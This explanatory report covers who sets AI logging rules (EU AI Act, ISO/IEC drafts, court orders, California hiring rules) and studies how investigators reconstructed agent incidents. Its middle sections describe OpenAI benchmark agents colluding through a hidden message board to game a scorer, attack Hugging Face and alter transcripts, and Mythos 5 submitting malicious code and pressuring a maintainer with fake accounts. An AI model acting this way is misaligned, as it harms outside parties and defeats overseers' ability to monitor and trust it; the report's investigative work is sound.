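# Who Decides What AI Systems Must Record, and How Logging Requirements Are Specified

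## What counts as a record, and who can require one

AI record-keeping means keeping information about how a company built an AI system and what the system did in use. Much of it is automatic. While a system runs, software can write a log, a time-ordered set of entries about events. An event is a change in the system or its surroundings that a logging rule can require someone to record. Records include logs, as well as test results, design documents, stored versions of a model and incident reports.

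Legislatures, standards committees, sector regulators, judges and the companies that build or use AI systems each decide part of what those systems must record, and they do so for different reasons. A regulator may need to know why a thousand systems failed in the same minute, while a person refused a loan by a bank wants to know about that one decision.

### From the conversation to the company

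The outermost layer of a record consists of the user's inputs and the system's outputs. A log of these covers most of what a plain chatbot does, but only a small part of what an AI agent does. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by operating other software. Each of these operations, such as running a command or opening a web page, is a tool call, and a long task can involve thousands of them.

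The record of one agent's run is its transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, its constraints, the available tools and the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of whatever the user writes. Execution is a loop. The model writes text, often including a chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts), and the text triggers a tool call. The result or error message becomes part of what the model reads at the next step, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. The outputs are the final answer and, in a test, the grading. The model's developer may hold some of these pieces and the business running the agent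 others, so it can be difficult to work out exactly what an agent saw.

Final results hide much of what an agent did to reach them. A coding agent whose repair passes every test may have diagnosed the bug, or may have copied the fix from the project's version history. When Kirgis and colleagues read transcripts from a test of airline customer-service agents, they found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. After they dropped those tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

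Chain of thought is probably the part of a transcript that investigators most want to see, but it is not the most reliable evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of agent incidents into flaws in how the developer built the system, the circumstances of the task, and errors in how the agent interpreted or acted on the information it had. They treat user prompts as evidence about circumstances only, and written reasoning as evidence about all three. They also cite research in which OpenAI's models wrote openly about cheating on a task before they cheated. But they acknowledge that the written reasoning is not always the reasoning that produced the action, and that penalising a model for such thoughts can lead it to hide the behaviour. Investigators therefore still have to check the reasoning against the tool calls.

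The system prompt and settings affect what appears in the transcript, but users seldom see them. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A record of only what users saw would have included the strange answers but not their cause. Settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, matter mostly for replay. This means running the same model again in a reconstructed situation to see whether and why it behaves the same way.

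Replay also requires the right model. A version name doesn't reliably identify it, because a company can change the model behind the name. The logging tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, therefore records both the model a researcher requested and the one the company reports supplying. The most reliable record is a stored copy of the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model.

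Training and test records are more internal, and sometimes only they can explain a fault. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suggested that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused this in combination. An outsider without a log of the changes between versions could not even have formed that hypothesis.

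The innermost layer is what staff knew and decided, such as who approved a release or set aside a warning. No logging component captures this, but emails, minutes and private notes may, and courts can order their disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal in a copyright case.

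### One log entry

An invented entry from a lender's AI agent might look like this:

```
time:           2026-11-03T14:22:07Z
source:         loan agent, tool gateway
event type:     tool call
content:        credit-file lookup, applicant 48213, 3 items found
model version:  lender-model-4.1
```

The first four fields follow *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard on AI logging from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Under the draft, a log entry can include a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, the content itself and a severity label.

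These five lines show that the agent opened a credit file at 14:22, but not what the three items contained, what the applicant had typed, what instructions the lender had given, why the agent opened the file, what it then decided, or whether an employee approved the step. For security-critical actions, a voluntary standard for AI systems from the security organisation OWASP would put that approval on record. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes the standard's requirement that audit logs capture the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

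Other log entries could supply much of the missing information if something links them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, distinguishes among logs of single calls, logs that link every step of one run, and logs of messages between agents. A company can record every call its agents make and still be unable to tell which calls belonged to the same loan application. Even a full transcript can leave out relevant information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent operating a web browser, whose log may not show whether the user or the agent had accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

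### Two kinds of inquiry

How much these gaps matter depends on who is asking for the record. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines "AI incident" broadly enough to cover both an injury to one person and the disruption of a power grid. Those events require different evidence, so two narrower terms are more useful.

A catastrophic-risk investigation examines an event in which AI caused very large harm, or a near miss in which it could have. The recent test case is the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators need to find out how a system came to behave as it did and whether it, or other copies of it, would do so again. To do this, they need whole transcripts, the links between agents, stored weights for replay, the training and test history, and evidence of what staff knew. They also need assurance that no person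 or AI system with access to the logs has edited them.

A consumer-harm dispute is a complaint or lawsuit over harm to an identifiable person, such as a refused loan or a harmful chatbot conversation. The evidence is narrower and consists of what the system received about that person, what it produced, which version was running at the time, and whether a human reviewed the result. But it may have to be kept for years, because people often discover harm late, and it is of little use to a claimant who has no right to see it.

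A logging rule can serve one person who needs the records well and be nearly useless to another. In the lender's case, the applicant would want to know what the three credit items were and whether any of them was wrong. An investigator of a market-wide failure would care little about those items and would want to know whether thousands of agents had made the same lookup in the same second.

### Five duties

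AI logging can involve five separate duties, which are often discussed as if they were one: being able to log, logging, keeping the logs, disclosing them and reporting incidents. The European Union's general law on AI shows why they need to be distinguished.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems, which are subject to the Act's strictest product requirements, "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". This means that systems must be designed so that they can log events. The ISO/IEC draft requires actual logging while the system runs: "Events shall be logged in relation to inputs or outputs".

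Article 19 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, separately requires the provider to keep logs for a period suited to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control, so it excludes logs held solely by the deployer, the organisation using the system.

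Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, a provider must give access to the logs it controls when a competent authority makes a reasoned request. The authority must treat what it receives as confidential. Article 21 does not give access to people with complaints.

Reporting an incident means writing a new document, usually before anyone knows the full story. *Article 73*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's site, gives the provider of a high-risk system at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died and two for the most widespread kinds. The first report may be incomplete. The article also in effect makes the system itself evidence, because until the provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

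A company can satisfy some of these duties and still leave an investigator without logs. Its product may be able to log but have logging switched off, or the company may delete its logs after six months, before a lawsuit is filed in the second year. Ezell and colleagues deliberately separate reporting from retention by proposing that incident reports include redacted logs and the exact model version, while developers keep the complete logs in case an investigator asks for them.

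### Where a requirement comes from

A statute is the most visible source of logging requirements, and it can bind a whole economy. Regulators make rules under powers delegated by statute. These rules usually cover one industry, such as aviation or securities trading, so they can be more exact about what to record. Committees of experts write technical standards, which are voluntary in themselves, though a law can give them weight. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Following a voluntary framework, such as the OWASP standard, creates no such presumption.

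Contracts can increase or reduce the records a company keeps. Under "zero data retention" agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic agree not to store an approved customer's data unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues, who describe these agreements, concede that they may make a fuller investigation of an incident impossible.

Where no outside rule applies, the company decides which records to keep and for how long. As of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Under such a policy, if a conversation injured someone but the company detected no breach, the record could be gone after a month.

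A court order can override all of this, as one did in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. OpenAI's policy was to keep temporary chats, and outputs to businesses using its models through their own software, for 30 days. On May 13, 2025, a judge ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended that duty as of September 26 but required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside. In an October update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), OpenAI announced that it no longer had to retain new consumer content indefinitely.

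The plaintiffs had to litigate disclosure separately. OpenAI proposed to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs and hand over only those. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the magistrate judge rejected this proposal, and in January 2026 the district judge upheld an order for 20 million logs. The National Law Review reports that the court considered users' privacy sufficiently protected because the sample had been reduced from tens of billions of logs, identifying details would be removed, and a protective order limited use. In March the magistrate judge ordered 88 million more, Bloomberg Law reported. A court can therefore obtain records on a scale that few statutes provide for, but only after somebody sues, and a preservation order cannot recover what the company has already deleted.

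### Why laws state a purpose and leave out the fields

Legislatures rarely write lists of log fields. Article 12 of the EU AI Act includes a short list for certain biometric systems, but otherwise names the purposes that logs must serve, such as identifying risks and monitoring a system in operation. The appliedAI Institute's compliance guide, *Record-keeping*, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. *Agentic process evidence* likewise finds no format in the Act for recording an agent session.

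There are decent reasons for a law not to list exactly what must be logged. One article has to cover products as different as a credit-scoring model and a machine component, and a list that suited either would burden the other. Parliaments would also be slow to update it. A more basic difficulty, noted in the ISO/IEC draft, is that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". Logging also costs money, can slow a system down and accumulates personal data, so somebody has to weigh its benefits against these drawbacks case by case.

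The drawback is that the law depends on standards that legislators do not control. Before the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, the European Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk duties until it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and Parliament refused and chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 12 will apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) also gives 2028 as the year the whole Act is expected to be in effect. In June 2026 neither of the two logging standards meant to supply the detail was final, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. Under the ISO/IEC draft, organisations are to select events according to risk and to explain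 and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, so an engineer at the company whose product is under scrutiny can end up deciding much of what is recorded.

Five questions therefore help in comparing one rule with another:

1. Who wrote it? A company drafting its own logging rule has reasons to leave things out that a regulator does not share.
2. Whom does it bind, and at what stage? A duty on the developer before sale produces different records from a duty on the user of the system afterwards.
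3. What must they record? "Events relevant to risk" and "the start and end time of each use" are both logging requirements, but only the latter lets an outsider check compliance without first arguing about what was relevant.
4. How long must they keep it, and how securely? A tamper-evident log, built so that later changes or deletions can be detected, is worth more in a contested case than an ordinary file.
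5. Who may read it? The answer may be the company alone, an authority on request, a court, or the person whom the system harmed.

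## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what investigators could and could not establish

### What an investigator needs

Investigators of an AI incident usually start from the harm and work back to its causes, as aviation investigators do. A standard aviation classification traces an accident from the organisation behind the flight, through supervision and working conditions, to the unsafe act. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents and divide causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

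System factors include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors include an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with false information. A cognitive error can occur when the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

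Ezell and colleagues tried the method on EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information suggested causes of each type. Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, an attacker could put them in an inbox that Copilot read, and the model had acted on them. But the researchers could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Those faults probably need different repairs. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the model's written reasoning, the intermediate prompts and the documentation of Copilot's defences.

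Ezell and colleagues match types of record to the causes they can help identify:

| Record | Causes it helps identify |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, design documents, change logs | System |
| User prompts, outside information the agent read, details of its tools | Contextual |
| Chain of thought, responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers | All three |
| Model version and settings, access to the model itself | All three, mainly through replay |

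They recommend that developers keep complete activity logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation is needed. When agents make purchases, help with financial decisions or view weapons-related content, developers could keep the logs for longer from the start. Developers should also have a secure way to let investigators use the model.

On July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published its own list of what investigators would need to do. METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or closely review inquiries into the worst incidents. These researchers would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts,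 interview staff, and search the training data with AI classifiers to see how often similar incidents had occurred during training. For the most thorough inquiries, METR adds ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Few investigators will get all of this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an investigator's access matters more than the type of AI system. With white-box access, an investigator has the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. Grey-box access covers records of the system in use, such as prompts, logs and tool calls, but not the model's internals. With black-box access, an investigator sees only inputs, outputs and other visible behaviour, and depends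 on the developer for anything more.

They illustrate this with an invented case, in which a financial adviser's AI agent begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer has white-box access and can, with high confidence, trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples. The advisory firm has grey-box access. It can show that a suspicious document in the agent's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, but it cannot look inside the model. The regulator has black-box access and can show only that the behaviour is systematic. By the time it asks, the developer has already updated the model.

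Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The contents of a chip's memory may last less than one request. The exact text given to the model is usually lost unless someone was already recording it, and databases change as people add and remove documents. Weights and training data last longest and often explain the most, but the developer usually keeps them. So the people an incident harms first tend to have the least access to the evidence that would explain it.

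### The attack

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began a series of large tests with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what followed. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and on July 11 hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face. About 700 had taken part by the time Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

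Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

The incident is the nearest available test of a catastrophic-risk investigation, though it was not a catastrophe itself. The agents reached private database records and code, but no deaths or damage to essential services have been reported. Hundreds of agents acted together for days against an outside company without their developer noticing, and outsiders then got to examine the raw records and publish an account of what was missing. Investigators of a much worse incident would have similar questions, possibly with less cooperation from the company.

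Hugging Face could use its records to count what the agents did to its systems, while OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning offered evidence of their motives. OpenAI and others initially reported that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

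### Six days on site

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published on August 26. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

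OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to the incident. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

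The agreement excluded several of METR's other questions. The investigators were not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned fixes.

OpenAI also set the dates, from June 26, when a model first gained administrator access to the repository, to July 13, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. These dates are reasonable for an account of the attack, but they leave out much of what happened before and after it. In a public talk, OpenAI said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13.

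OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It let METR directly quote at most thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI had included more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased others in the published version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

Set against METR's own list, the access looked like this:

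| Access METR had called for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5 percent of the agents, but not the model behind the rest |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | Outside the agreed scope |

In the terms that Dehghantanha and Homayoun use, this was good grey-box access, even though the investigators were sitting in the developer's own offices.

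### Gaps in the evidence

OpenAI selected the data, and its first selection was far from complete. The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. OpenAI had assembled the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell how much that search had missed.

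The investigators checked how complete their set of transcripts was by using the message board, a separate record of the same events. They tried to trace 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to the agents that had written them, and could match only three to a transcript in the set. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. By then, METR had already sent OpenAI a much expanded draft.

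For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, supplying every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that contained the message board's address. The investigators received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They picked 100 messages at random, found the exact action behind 93 of them, and identified a likely author for nearly all the rest. METR concluded that its dataset covered a little over 90 percent of the board's activity and included the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of it.

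I would trust these figures more than most in METR's report, but they cover only one message board, and agents also communicated elsewhere, including on outside services.

OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication that passed through the repository. METR found this consistent with its own understanding but did not check it carefully.

Most of the transcripts were also missing small pieces. The agents' software containers sometimes reset, which erased recent activity, and some transcripts broke off early. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was.

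Some earlier records were lost after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI investigated and, two days later, moved to a fresh copy of the repository, which it says erased every message the agents had left there. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date, in which an agent had already found other agents trading help. For the rest of that period, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

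The missing times are more surprising, because a timestamp is among the most basic contents of a log entry. The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end for each run, and some runs lasted for days. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct times for individual actions within the available time and computing power. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance in a reply from a website, and spaced the steps in between evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at one step and 14:10 twenty steps later, the method dated the fifth of those steps to 14:02:30.

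They tested the method by hiding a known time and predicting it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates fell within five minutes. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, and where they were sparse, one estimate was about nine hours out. OpenAI then retrieved exact times for 20 actions. Ten of these checked the times that agents had seen, which were right to within seconds, and ten checked the estimates in between, which were right to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but less useful for deciding which of two agents acted first when they acted within a few minutes of each other. The 20 retrievals also suggest that OpenAI's systems held exact times for at least some actions, but in a form that nobody could quickly join to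 the transcripts.

The most serious gap was that the outside team could not run the main model. They could only read what it had written, and could not test how it would behave in a changed situation. About 95 percent of the agents ran on this model, a research model that OpenAI had not intended for release. After the incident the company "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and said that its own researchers could not use it either. There is an obvious safety reason for restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company. The encryption suggests that OpenAI still has the weights, so a later investigator might be able to use them.

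The three investigators could not read all of that writing either, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of it was wrong. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. In a third case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

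GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any. It also worried that reading about agents colluding might make the model more likely to collude. METR still thinks the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI help.

Finally, the agents had altered some of the transcripts, about 7 percent by METR's estimate. Every alteration METR found was small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

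### What the evidence could support

The investigators' findings are firmest on the attack's scale, its sequence and the collaboration between agents, because the message board and the transcripts support each other on these points and a modest error in either would not change the findings. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part in the attack. The transcripts also show that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task, and that ethical reservations rarely changed what they did.

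Investigators could also establish much about contextual causes. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. An agent with an impossible task had a reason to look for a way around it, and the shared repository put it in contact with other agents in the same position. But the instructions told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail.

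Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers to their tasks. They did not submit them because they had read the benchmark's paper and mistakenly inferred that a scorer would examine their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could apparently have received full marks without accessing Hugging Face. The transcripts alone would have shown what the agents believed, but investigators also needed to know how OpenAI had configured the test to see that the belief was false.

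The account of system factors is incomplete. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers on the board. Investigators did not pursue this because it was out of scope, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained and used the research model.

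METR's negative findings also deserve less weight than its positive ones. One example of concealment proves that it happened, but whether a search finds more depends on the ability and honesty of the model doing it. METR's searches found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. They found little reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to hiding from automated security checks. METR acknowledges that the searches could have missed stronger examples, particularly if there were only a few.

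Some readers thought the terms of the inquiry unacceptable because the investigators could not use the model responsible for 95 percent of the activity and had relied on another model that had taken part to analyse the evidence. They argued that this method would have failed completely if the models had been scheming together. Another reader replied that OpenAI had at least let the team return twice when its initial access proved inadequate.

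METR defends the arrangement as a strong precedent. OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and raised the limits on how fast they could process them. OpenAI staff answered questions during an unusually busy period. METR also discloses that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

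The critics are right about the questions that matter most for preventing a recurrence, because nobody outside OpenAI could test why the research model behaved as it did. Their case against the basic chronology is weaker, because that chronology rests partly on plain text searches and comparisons of separate records. METR's disclosure is also a reason to support legal duties for developers, since an investigator who can enter only by invitation has to consider whether it will be invited again.

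### Replay in the UK incident

Investigators could study another incident that month in a different way. On July 28, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, noticed unusual data transfers during a test of models' hacking abilities. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Mythos 5.

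In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In its reasoning, the model called the people it targeted "personas" and treated them as simulated parts of the exercise. An investigator with only the transcript might have concluded that the model acted this way because it mistook real people for simulated ones.

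Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, could test that explanation because they could still run the model. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary from the original transcript, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's tool calls, so its actions could not reach anyone. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

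Once the researchers had added about four pieces of evidence, most of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample with 16 additions, so a mistaken belief about the maintainer cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that would let it continue the task. They asked models whether the maintainer was real and counted how often each of 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid appeared. In one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project had an instruction file for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every invalid argument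 they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model tested, including less capable ones from the same company, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

Replay also let them put other models in the same position. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where those models, when asked, said that attacking would harm real people. In another 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, did so in 7 percent. These tests address whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, a question that METR's agreement with OpenAI had excluded.

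The re-enactment was imperfect because the model worked from a summary instead of its full history, and the simulator had to invent plausible replies. Some models notice such flaws, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it was too aware of being in a simulation. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they also more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. The experiments also relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers. They could not show what in training had produced the behaviour, because UK AISI lacked the necessary information about the training. On that question, UK AISI got only a little further with access to the model than METR had without it.

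Replay would still have been useful in the OpenAI case. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." With access to the research model, investigators could have rerun the agent with a task it could solve, or without its peers' messages, to see whether it still joined the attack. They had no such access, so the agent's stated reasons are plausible but nobody outside the company has tested them.

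### What a tamper-evident log would add

Better logging would have removed some of METR's other doubts. A common way to make a log tamper-evident uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string that changes if the data changes at all. Each entry is stored with a hash computed from both its own content and the previous entry's hash:

```
hash of entry 50 = H(content of entry 50, hash of entry 49)
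```

If someone later edits entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the operator must also keep recent hashes somewhere the intruder cannot reach. For logs of AI agents, this means a separate system that accepts new entries but does not let the agents change old ones. Dehghantanha and Homayoun similarly recommend preserving evidence after an incident by hashing the weights and datasets, exporting logs with hashes and timestamps, and documenting who has handled them.

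By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that hosted it and could have tampered with it. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely but cannot rule them out. A protected record of every change to the repository would probably have settled the question. It could also have supplied exact times and preserved activity that container resets erased.

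If log entries carry consecutive numbers and an outside party holds the latest hash, an investigator can see whether anything is missing from the data a company hands over. Such a log might have helped METR, which had to trace a sample of messages to estimate whether anything was missing.

A hash shows only that an entry has not changed since the system recorded it. If the entry was false to begin with, the log will preserve the falsehood, so the recorder has to observe actions directly instead of relying on reports from software that an agent may control. The log also omits anything the recorder did not capture, such as messages that agents exchanged on outside services, and it cannot show that a model's written reasoning was the reasoning behind its actions.

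Replay also requires a link between each log entry and the exact model that produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this model version attestation, which they describe as a verifiable, timestamped record of the model version, settings and retrieved data behind a given behaviour. They say the field still lacks this capability. Even with that link, METR's team would have needed OpenAI's permission to run the research model, and would have had far more transcripts than three people could read.

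## Hiring, credit and chatbot disputes: records about one person

A person turned down by an employer or lender may need only a few pages of records, but usually has no copy of them. Those pages should include the inputs, the output, the system version and the reason the company gave. If the person alleges discrimination, they also need data on how the system treated comparable people. This data is the hardest to obtain because it comes from the files of applicants outside the dispute.

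While the EU classes most AI for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk, the United States relies mainly on employment and credit rules that predate the technology, and on a few new state laws.

### California's four-year rule

In 2025 California extended its employment-discrimination regulations to automated tools, effective October 1. Employers must now keep hiring and personnel records for four years instead of two. *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (Data Protection Report, 2025) quotes the list of covered records, which includes applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data". The four years run from the creation of the record or the personnel decision, whichever is later, according to *AI and Employee Data* (2026). The general federal requirement for private employers is one year.

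*California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems* (Ebbink, Kahf and Khan, 2025) describes a broad new category that includes data about applicants and data used to develop or customise a tool. An earlier draft covered "any data used in the process of developing and/or applying machine learning" for such a tool. Read literally, this wording could have covered the training data of a general language model that an employer only rented. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership objected in its *Response by the CIPL to the CCRC's Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2024) that the draft raised privacy problems. The final text covers development data only if someone used it to build or adapt the tool for a particular employer.

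Four years is a sensible period because a worker has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department. Once an employer learns of a complaint, state law requires it to keep the relevant records until the case is over.

The regulations also treat a vendor that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, so the vendor may be liable too. The vendor often holds the scores and the model, so to meet its own duty, the employer needs a contract that lets it retrieve them.

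California's rule preserves existing records, but it doesn't require vendors to design tools that record the reasons for their results. If the software stores only a score, the employer can keep that score for four years and still have no explanation for it. The regulations do put some pressure on employers to create records of bias testing. A court may consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results, and it may also consider a lack of testing.

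### One application

Suppose Dana applies to be a warehouse supervisor in Fresno. A screening tool scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. Dana scores 61 and receives a rejection 40 minutes after applying. She suspects that the tool favours men.

| Record | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The application Dana sent | What she told the employer | Whether the tool read it correctly |
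| The data the tool extracted | A factual error, such as a job that ended in 2024 entered as ending in 2021 | Whether the error changed the result |
| The score, the cut-off and the time of each step | That she fell below the line, and how long anyone had to look at her file | Why she scored 61 |
| The version and settings | Which system an expert would have to rerun | Anything about the result, unless the expert can use that version |
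| Other applicants' scores and outcomes | Whether women passed less often than men | Whether the job justified the difference |
| Bias tests and the employer's response | What the employer knew beforehand | How the tool treated Dana |

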